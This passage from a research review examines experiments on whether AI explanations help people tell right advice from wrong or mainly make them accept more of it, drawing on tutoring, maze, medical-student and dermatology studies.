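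The empty explanation had no clear effect on the trust students reported, but those who saw it still accepted more recommendations than those who saw no explanation, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. At least part of the effect of explanations seems to come from the presence of a reason, as in Eiband's diet app. Without the empty version, the researchers could easily have concluded that students followed recommendations because they understood the reasons.

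This result is fragile. The test for the empty explanation gave p = 0.039, but it was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The published statistics also fit groups of only 9 to 11 students, so the click records of several students seem to be missing. Ooge and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of clicks between the real and empty explanations, which would show how much the content added. They also suggest another reason for the low acceptance in the group without explanations. These students had no other information about the exercises, and may have gone to the full list because it labelled each one as easy, average or hard.

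The students' comments show how differently they read the empty explanation. One wrote that "the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm". Others noticed that the explanation gave no real reason, and asked for one. Two students in the group with no explanation believed that they had received one.

A larger experiment, reported in *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation in a K-12 Math Recommender System*, also found more clicks on recommendations that came with reasons. It involved 281 students at a Japanese high school, and the explanations estimated a quiz's difficulty and how much the student would learn from it. Researchers in this field often treated greater acceptance as a success. Dai, Takami and colleagues, in *Beyond recommendation acceptance*, list persuasiveness among the qualities that explanations should improve, and note that little research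 had looked past acceptance to learning. Greater acceptance is a reasonable goal if the recommended exercises suit the students, but a bad sign if students also accept more exercises that are far too easy or too hard. Click rates don't distinguish between these cases.

### On-screen agents that contradict each other

In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) reported two experiments in which they deliberately gave learners wrong information. Learners discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, or agents, one playing a tutor and the other a fellow student. The agents sometimes contradicted each other. The researchers expected contradictions and errors to confuse learners, and the confusion to make them think harder.

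In *Promoting Learning by Inducing and Scaffolding Cognitive Disequilibrium and Confusion*, a University of Memphis dissertation, Lehman used a single tutor agent that gave false feedback, such as telling learners that their correct answers were wrong. Learners reported feeling confused after this feedback, and under certain conditions they were also better at applying what they had learned to new situations.

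Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser argue that students learn from the reflection it takes to resolve confusion, not from confusion alone. They expect little learning from students who lack the motivation or ability to resolve it, or who get too little help doing so. In *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, Lehman and Graesser (2014) report that their earlier experiments had both confused learners and increased learning. They then studied whether the role of the contradicting agent matters, since learners may take an objection from a tutor more seriously than one from a fellow student.

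These experiments come closer to testing judgement than the studies of hints do, because learners had to deal with false claims. But the share of learners who were confused doesn't show how many would have rejected the false claim. If a learner correctly answers that a study needs a control group and the tutor replies that it doesn't, a confused learner might keep the right answer, give it up or remain unsure. Correct feedback can be just as confusing when it conflicts with a learner's mistaken belief.

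Two agents who contradict each other also show the learner that at least one of them is wrong. A pupil working with one chatbot usually gets no such signal. Lehman's false feedback is closer to that situation, although the learners in the example above had already worked out the right answer and could compare it with the tutor's claim. A learner who asks because they have no answer would have less reason to feel confused, and might accept the reply. The physics learners who watched Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's misleading video found it as convincing as a correct one.

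### Too little wrong advice to measure judgement

When nearly all of a tutor's hints are right, a study can measure how often learners accept right advice (H) but has almost no data on how often they accept wrong advice (F). A rise in acceptance or trust could therefore come from better judgement or from compliance.

Some of the advice in these studies was probably poor. The software that Conati and colleagues used gives a hint when it classifies a student as likely to learn little. In an earlier evaluation, it classified students correctly about 84% of the time, so some students probably received hints they didn't need. The explanation pages could have helped them notice. For instance, a student who kept resetting a problem to test different ideas could have read that the software counted frequent resets as a sign of weak learning, and reasonably ignored the hint. In another evaluation,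 students followed about 73% of the hints, but that figure doesn't separate the hints that suited them from those that didn't.

Recommended exercises pose another difficulty because an exercise is not right or wrong in the way an answer is. A researcher would have to decide in advance which recommendations were bad for a particular student. The software could, for example, offer some exercises far above or below the student's level, and the researcher could then compare how often students accepted each type. Wiski recommended only exercises that it rated as suitable.

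Rule-based tutors are still in use, and a 2025 trial tested warning messages in one. But researchers need a steady supply of wrong advice to measure F, and later experiments created it by planting errors in language models' feedback.

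## Experiments that add or remove an explanation

To test how an explanation affects judgement, researchers can show people the same advice with and without it, and make some of the advice wrong. If they assign the two versions at random, any reliable change in how often people accept right advice (H) or wrong advice (F) comes from the explanation.

Most participants in these experiments are adults paid a small amount to answer questions online, not students taking a course. They have no reason to learn the material, and nobody tests them on it later. The results therefore show how explanations affect immediate decisions, but offer only indirect evidence of how explanations might affect a learner over a term.

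### Explanations for hard questions

Kim and colleagues ran one of these experiments with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They received advice from Theta, a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked a language model why that answer was correct.

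Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers didn't tell participants this, or whether their own answers were right. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. Every participant saw each type of response once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers (H) | Agreed with wrong answers (F) | d' | c |
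|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The percentages come from Kim and colleagues and pool all participants. The values of d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are approximations calculated from those percentages.

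Two values of d' are negative, meaning that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers wanted questions that most people couldn't answer. They tried 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Guessing would give a score of about half, so the wrong answers to these questions must have seemed more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

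Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6 points. d' rose by 0.17, which is only about as large as its standard error, so this is weak evidence of better judgement. With sources, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by more (8.7 points) than with right ones (6.5 points), and d' fell slightly. The change in acceptance bias was much more consistent, as explanations lowered c by about 0.25 with or without sources. They therefore mainly made people readier to accept what Theta told them.

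Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Explanations raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants thus found explained wrong answers as well justified as explained right ones, much like the physics learners who watched Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's two videos. Explanations also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers, whether the response was right or wrong.

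After each response, participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. Explanations reduced the share who wrote a question almost as much when Theta was wrong (from 65.3% to 27.6%) as when it was right (from 71.4% to 28.2%). This could matter a lot in tutoring, where asking a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways for a learner to uncover a mistake.

Follow-up questions don't always help. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT itself to answer questions while thinking aloud. They ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then suggested further prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, and had the participants try again. They changed their answers in only 3 of the 47 cases, all from wrong to right.

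The interviews give some idea of why explanations are so persuasive. One participant thought an explanation good enough to "put this on my homework and submit it". Nine of the 16 treated subject explanations as system explanations, believing that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected that idea.

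### Sources and contradictions

Unlike explanations, links to sources mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. On their own, links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. d' rose by 0.49, roughly three times its standard error, while c hardly changed.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and participants overall clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The table below compares cases with and without a click.

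| When Theta gave sources | Correct final answer when Theta was right | Correct final answer when Theta was wrong | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% | 0.57 |
| Participant didn't click | 74.8% | 24.2% | −0.03 |

The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole gap. Even after clicking, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people notice them first.

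Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader can see that this is only about half without knowing any geography. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

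The researchers found these contradictions in the model's text rather than adding them, so the three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have put people off a right answer. People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, so a self-contradictory explanation did little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of having one.

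The choice between explanations and sources depends partly on how accurate the chatbot is. In the experiment, people gave the correct final answer 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, the figures would have been 72.1% with explanations and 69.2% with sources. People would still have accepted 83% of wrong answers with explanations, compared with 68% with sources.

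### When the AI is usually right

Another experiment used an AI that was right more often than Theta. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them had bought or assessed used cars before, so they had more relevant knowledge than Kim's participants. Everyone in the study saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw the model's explanation.

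People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. By the same approximate calculation as before, explanations raised d' from 0.27 to 0.35, an increase smaller than its standard error, and lowered c from −0.39 to −0.49.

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%, and the researchers had predicted an improvement before they collected the data. But because the AI was right three times out of four, people could make more correct decisions just by accepting more of its advice. A person who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, higher than any group's score. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them distinguish its good advice from its bad advice.

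The experiment also tested another way of revealing the AI's reasoning. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. Some participants saw all three verdicts, and others saw only the combined one. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts matched, so a match was no reason to trust the advice more.

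| Cars where the separate verdicts matched | Followed right advice (H) | Followed wrong advice (F) | Approximate d' | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants saw only the combined verdict | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 | −0.43 |
| Participants saw all three verdicts | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 | −0.76 |

People were much more willing to accept the advice, right or wrong, when they saw that the two separate verdicts matched. Seeing that the verdicts differed barely affected what they did. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, so even in ordinary use a match would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. A pupil who asks a chatbot to solve a problem by a second method could be reassured by a matching answer in the same way.

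Explanations had a similar effect in a third experiment, in which people learned after every case whether they had been right. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 adults. Some predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and others predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. All saw predictions by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

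Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, and none of the explanation styles measurably improved accuracy. The researchers had expected the most persuasive style to win the most agreement. Instead, agreement seemed to tail off, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Tutors normally explain things in the neutral style, which did raise agreement.

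### Mazes and the cost of checking

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its errors easy to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the real exit among four in a maze, of the kind Fok and Weld later used as their main example. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests.

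The similar accuracy was deliberate, because it meant that people couldn't do better just by accepting every answer. An influential earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), had also used tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well, including judging the tone of reviews and answering questions about a passage of text. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations in that study increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, even when people had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they would have without it.

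Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people might have accepted these wrong answers because checking them took too much effort. Reading an explanation of a passage can take about as long as reading the passage, so the explanation doesn't make checking easier. In their account, a person weighs effort against benefit when choosing whether to accept the AI's answer, work the problem out alone or check the answer using the explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem and the person cares enough about being right.

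The maze experiments varied each of these things. In some, the AI drew its route on the maze. In others, it listed the turns in words, such as "left, up, right". When its answer was wrong, its route always passed through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a large maze | Fell |
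| Described the route in words, on any size of maze | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a large maze and turned it blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The first four rows compare each explanation with the AI's answer alone. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people, so it doesn't mean that a clear enough explanation would always prevent overreliance. On large mazes, the drawn route also raised overall accuracy, so people probably weren't just rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were right, which would have lost them many right answers.

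These results support the idea that explanations help when people can check them. They also count against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, because the written directions did not make participants accept more wrong answers. But a list of turns has none of the fluency of Theta's paragraphs and contains no argument that could convince the reader. The participants had also practised with the AI beforehand and seen it make mistakes, whereas Kim's participants never learned that Theta had been wrong.

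Making answers easy to check is harder in most school subjects than in mazes. Everyone who attempts a maze knows that the route can't go through a wall, so checking takes only effort. A pupil who lacks the rule needed to check a tutor's working can't make up for that with more effort, however big the reward. The maze results apply best to problems where the pupil knows how to test an answer but struggles to produce one. For example, a pupil who can't easily solve 2x + 5 = 11 may still be able to put x = 3 back into the equation and see that it works.

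Even for adults, explanations that are much easier to check than the problem itself seem to be uncommon. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos said that developers had few techniques for producing them and that "maybe we need to build some."

### What the combined results show

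Several researchers have pooled experiments on explanations, mostly measuring how often people reach the right decision. The pooled results show roughly how much explanations usually change that rate, but they can't show whether people judge the advice better or just accept more of it from an accurate AI.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help. Most of that benefit seems to come from the advice, because people who had both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone, in data from 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people with advice alone.

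Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using signs such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or selective reporting of results.

| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding an explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The type of explanation made no clear difference. But Haag's analysis covered methods such as highlighting the data that most influenced a prediction or showing similar examples, not fluent text written by a language model, so the results may not carry over to conversations with a chatbot. The analysis also left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations.

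Explanations might work better if people found out afterwards whether the advice had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* by reanalysing 74 studies from an earlier review. They compared how well people did when working with an AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

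This would make sense if feedback taught people which features of an explanation go with wrong answers. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned only some of their participants to receive it. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. In Marusich's experiment, everyone got feedback after each of the 20 cases, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. People may need more practice than that, or feedback on the explanation as well as the answer.

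## Experiments with medical students and inexperienced tutors

Medical students are more like the learners who use AI tutors than adults paid to answer questions online are. They have studied the subject, still make many mistakes and have reason to learn from them. Medical exam questions have agreed answers, so researchers can tell when advice is wrong, and they can compare the students with qualified doctors. Several experiments have used these advantages, and one made a similar comparison between trained tutors and people recruited online.

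### Advice on prescriptions

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In each case, they divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one for the patient, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates.

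GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help, and they read in the instructions that the AI was right more than 70% of the time. Some students, chosen at random, saw only the advice, and others also saw an explanation. The researchers also varied the format of the advice. Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another.

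The table shows the average share of points that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations also led students to concentrate their points on fewer drugs, a sign of greater certainty, whether the AI was right or wrong.

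Khanna and colleagues account for these results with a model of how students update their beliefs. It assumes that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its mistakes fall evenly on the other four drugs. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds on the recommended drug after the advice = odds before × [0.73 ÷ (0.27 ÷ 4)] × w

The number in square brackets is about 10.8. The last term, w, is the extra weight a student gives the advice because of the explanation, and it equals 1 if the explanation has no effect. A student who first gives a drug a 30% chance should raise that to 82% when the AI recommends it. If a persuasive explanation doubles the weight, the student raises it to 90% instead, which would be correct only if the AI were right about 84% of the time.

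In the model, w grows with how good the explanation seems. The model also assumes that explanations seem equally good on average whether the AI is right or wrong. A persuasive explanation therefore moves students towards the right drug when the AI is right and away from it when the AI is wrong.

The researchers also worked backwards from each student's answers to find how accurate the AI would have to be to justify them.

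| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the AI's true accuracy. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that students treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was when its advice was right and came with an explanation. But the gap was already 10.9 points when right advice came without one.

They also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations led students to shift their answers further, and this increase was larger when the AI was wrong. But students often favoured the right drug already, which left them less room to move when the AI recommended it. The figures in the table account for students' starting beliefs and show no such decline. Students gave right advice 8.1 points more weight than wrong advice without explanations,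 and 9.0 points more with them.

### Probabilities and first impressions

The researchers tested whether stated probabilities would make students more cautious about wrong advice. Instead, explanations seemed to do more harm in that format.

| Share of points on the right drug when the AI was wrong | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
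| Two choices with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

Khanna and colleagues suggest that an uncertain recommendation leaves students with doubts that a convincing explanation then removes. But the 3.1-point loss could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two losses, which is about as large as its standard error. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities did better when the advice was wrong (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes the right drug. The result is a poor reason to hide uncertainty from learners. Other trials have examined this question in tutors.

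Explanations mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed at first.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

They helped students give up a wrong first choice, but led them to abandon a right one by about the same amount. Weak students who were confident in their first answers gained the most overall, 9.9 points. Strong students who were unsure of themselves lost 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

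### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether explanations raise average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of advice that is right, the gain and the loss cancel out when:

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

This gives p = 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. Explanations improve the average decision if the AI is right more often than that. At GPT-4o's accuracy, they improved it by 3.3 points. The loss is uncertain, and in a second analysis Khanna and colleagues put it anywhere from 0.3 to 8.6 points. Even with a loss of 8.6 points, the break-even accuracy would be below 60%.

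This is a serious reply to the worry that explanations mislead people. An AI that was right less than half the time would be a poor tutor with or without explanations. With a more accurate AI, on these figures, withholding explanations would lose students more right answers than it saved. At GPT-4o's accuracy, withholding them would be better only if a point lost to wrong advice mattered about three and a half times as much as a point gained from right advice.

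But the break-even varies among students. The next table sorts them by how accurate they were before seeing the advice. The last column is calculated as above.

| Accuracy before advice | Gain when AI was right | Loss when AI was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 5.2 points | 2.6 points | 33% |
| Second quarter | 9.0 points | 4.6 points | 34% |
| Third quarter | 4.2 points | 5.2 points | 55% |
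| Highest quarter | 4.2 points | 10.0 points | 70% |

The weakest students had few right answers that a wrong explanation could lead them to change, so explanations would help them on balance even if the AI were fairly inaccurate. GPT-4o was barely accurate enough for its explanations to help the best students on balance.

Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only to weaker students. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone got explanations, but the 4.7 points is the gain among the weaker half. Averaged over all students, the gain is about 2.4 points, less than from giving explanations to everyone.

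The break-even also measures decisions rather than learning. A student who moves points to the right drug after reading an explanation may have learned when to prescribe it, or may only have believed the AI. The experiment ended with questionnaires, so it can't show which students would have made the right choice without help the next day. The harm of wrong advice is harder to weigh against the benefit of right advice in a lesson than in a single decision, because a student may apply a rule about a drug, true or false, to many later patients.

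### Students who were close to guessing

A second trial reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly divided 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements into three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no AI help, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw misleading explanations, which often used true statements to support a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports the main results.

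| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations harm novices on this task more than correct ones help them. The low scores make that hard to accept as a general rule. Exam questions of this kind often have five options, so a student who guessed every answer would score about 20%. The errors also fit guessing among five options, which would spread them evenly across the four wrong answers, about 25% each. In the group without explanations, 25% of the errors fell on the wrong option that the misleading explanations promoted.

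The students therefore had little knowledge for the misleading explanations to override. In that group, about 64% of answers were the promoted option. A quarter of the remaining 36% were right, again what guessing among the other four options would produce. The trial shows that a false explanation can steer students who don't know the answer, but it provides little evidence about whether one can make students doubt what they do know.

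The lack of benefit from correct explanations is more puzzling. Students who are guessing can't tell a true explanation from a false one, so a correct explanation that argued just as clearly for the right option should also have persuaded about 64% of them, but only 23% of answers were right. The correct explanations may have described the relevant medicine without pointing to an option as plainly as the incorrect ones did. In that case, the difference in their effects came from how the researchers wrote them.

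The confidence results are more convincing. Students' confidence rose by about half a point on the three-point scale whether the explanations were correct or misleading. With correct explanations, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but with misleading explanations they were about equally confident in both, so they could not use their doubts to decide which answers to check.

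In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students who worked with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one. They also did better than the model alone, so they must have rejected or improved on at least some of its wrong answers.

Supervision may matter too. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the trial by Teng and colleagues with a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported a better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, so the survey doesn't show whether they became better at spotting wrong advice.

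### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Some explanations point to evidence that the learner can inspect. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's prediction. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, for each one and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a written explanation for 20, with a heat map for 20 and with both for 20.

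Overall accuracy did not clearly differ among the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Yet they ranked written explanations highest on average. They also judged the AI that used heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations, although the two were right equally often.

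Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. The researchers could therefore study explanations that were mostly true but supported a false conclusion. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none.

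A learner who checks such an explanation may find nothing false in it. For example, an X-ray can show a cloudy patch where the text describes one, even if the text is wrong about the cause. Checking the facts therefore isn't enough unless the learner can also judge whether they support the conclusion.

Showing both kinds of explanation helped in one case, when right suggestions had accurate explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. Written explanations alone gave no such benefit. A heat map over an irrelevant part of the lung may have led participants to doubt text that otherwise sounded plausible. But designers can't count on this condition, since an AI may give a good explanation for a wrong suggestion.

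### Tutors and non-tutors judging praise

Written reasons had a similar effect in a task drawn from teaching. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether comments that tutors had written to praise a student were effective. Effective praise had to be, among other things, sincere, specific and focused on effort instead of talent. Everyone first completed a short lesson on the subject.

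Participants judged 20 comments without help and 20 with each of four versions of advice from GPT-4. One version gave only a verdict, one added written reasons, one highlighted the relevant words in the comment and one did both. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 comments in each set.

Written reasons made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on either. The table compares the versions with and without written reasons, leaving out those with highlighting. The values of d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are approximated from the group averages.

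| | Accepted right advice (H) | Accepted wrong advice (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Tutors, with written reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
| Non-tutors, verdict only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Non-tutors, with written reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

In both groups, written reasons lowered c and left d' about the same or slightly lower, as the persuasion account predicts. The reasons also added about five seconds to each decision without clearly improving accuracy. On average, both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

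The tutors rejected more wrong advice than the non-tutors, but they also rejected more right advice. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, the two groups had almost the same d', a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong. The tutors were therefore more reluctant to accept advice, but no better at judging it. Because the AI was usually right, this reluctance lowered their accuracy.

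The tutors had an average age of 22, and without AI they judged 69.6% of comments correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. Their training had given them no measurable advantage on this task, so the results don't show that expertise is useless. The training may have made them more confident in their own judgement without making it more accurate.

### Whether expertise protects people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited people with different levels of expertise: 623 members of the public, 320 medical students and 153 primary care doctors. The public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation by a language model.

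| Change in the public's accuracy, compared with no AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. By the same calculation as for Khanna's students, explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so they helped on average.

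The wrong explanations usually contained some truth. One explanation from the language model supported a false diagnosis of melanoma with the observation that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but this mole was asymmetric and harmless. A person without medical training had no way to know how much the asymmetry mattered.

The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 points, and wrong advice barely lowered it, with or without explanations. The medical students did the same task and relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Experts can test an explanation against what they know, Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. For a less experienced person, Xu says, "the explanation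 itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

The doctors' results are weak evidence for this account of expertise, though it is plausible. Without AI, the doctors named the right disease in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have accepted bad advice without any loss of accuracy.

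The comparison between students and doctors has a similar weakness, because its measure of deference also picks up lack of skill. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and a larger share of students than doctors met this definition. But someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, even without seeing any advice.

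Even the doctors seemed less resistant to the AI's advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Among those given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so a difference in skill is less likely to account for this, although only a few dozen doctors saw written explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors performed best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations, but that difference could easily be chance.

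Other studies disagree about how well experts resist wrong advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced doctors. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners, correct diagnoses of skin conditions fell by 24 percentage points after wrong advice, while the doctors' confidence rose. These doctors must have been right at first in at least 24% of those cases, so their accuracy had further to fall than that of the doctors in Xu's study.

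Training in AI doesn't guarantee protection against its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Doctors given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given one without. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers, but it grouped all the radiographers together regardless of experience.

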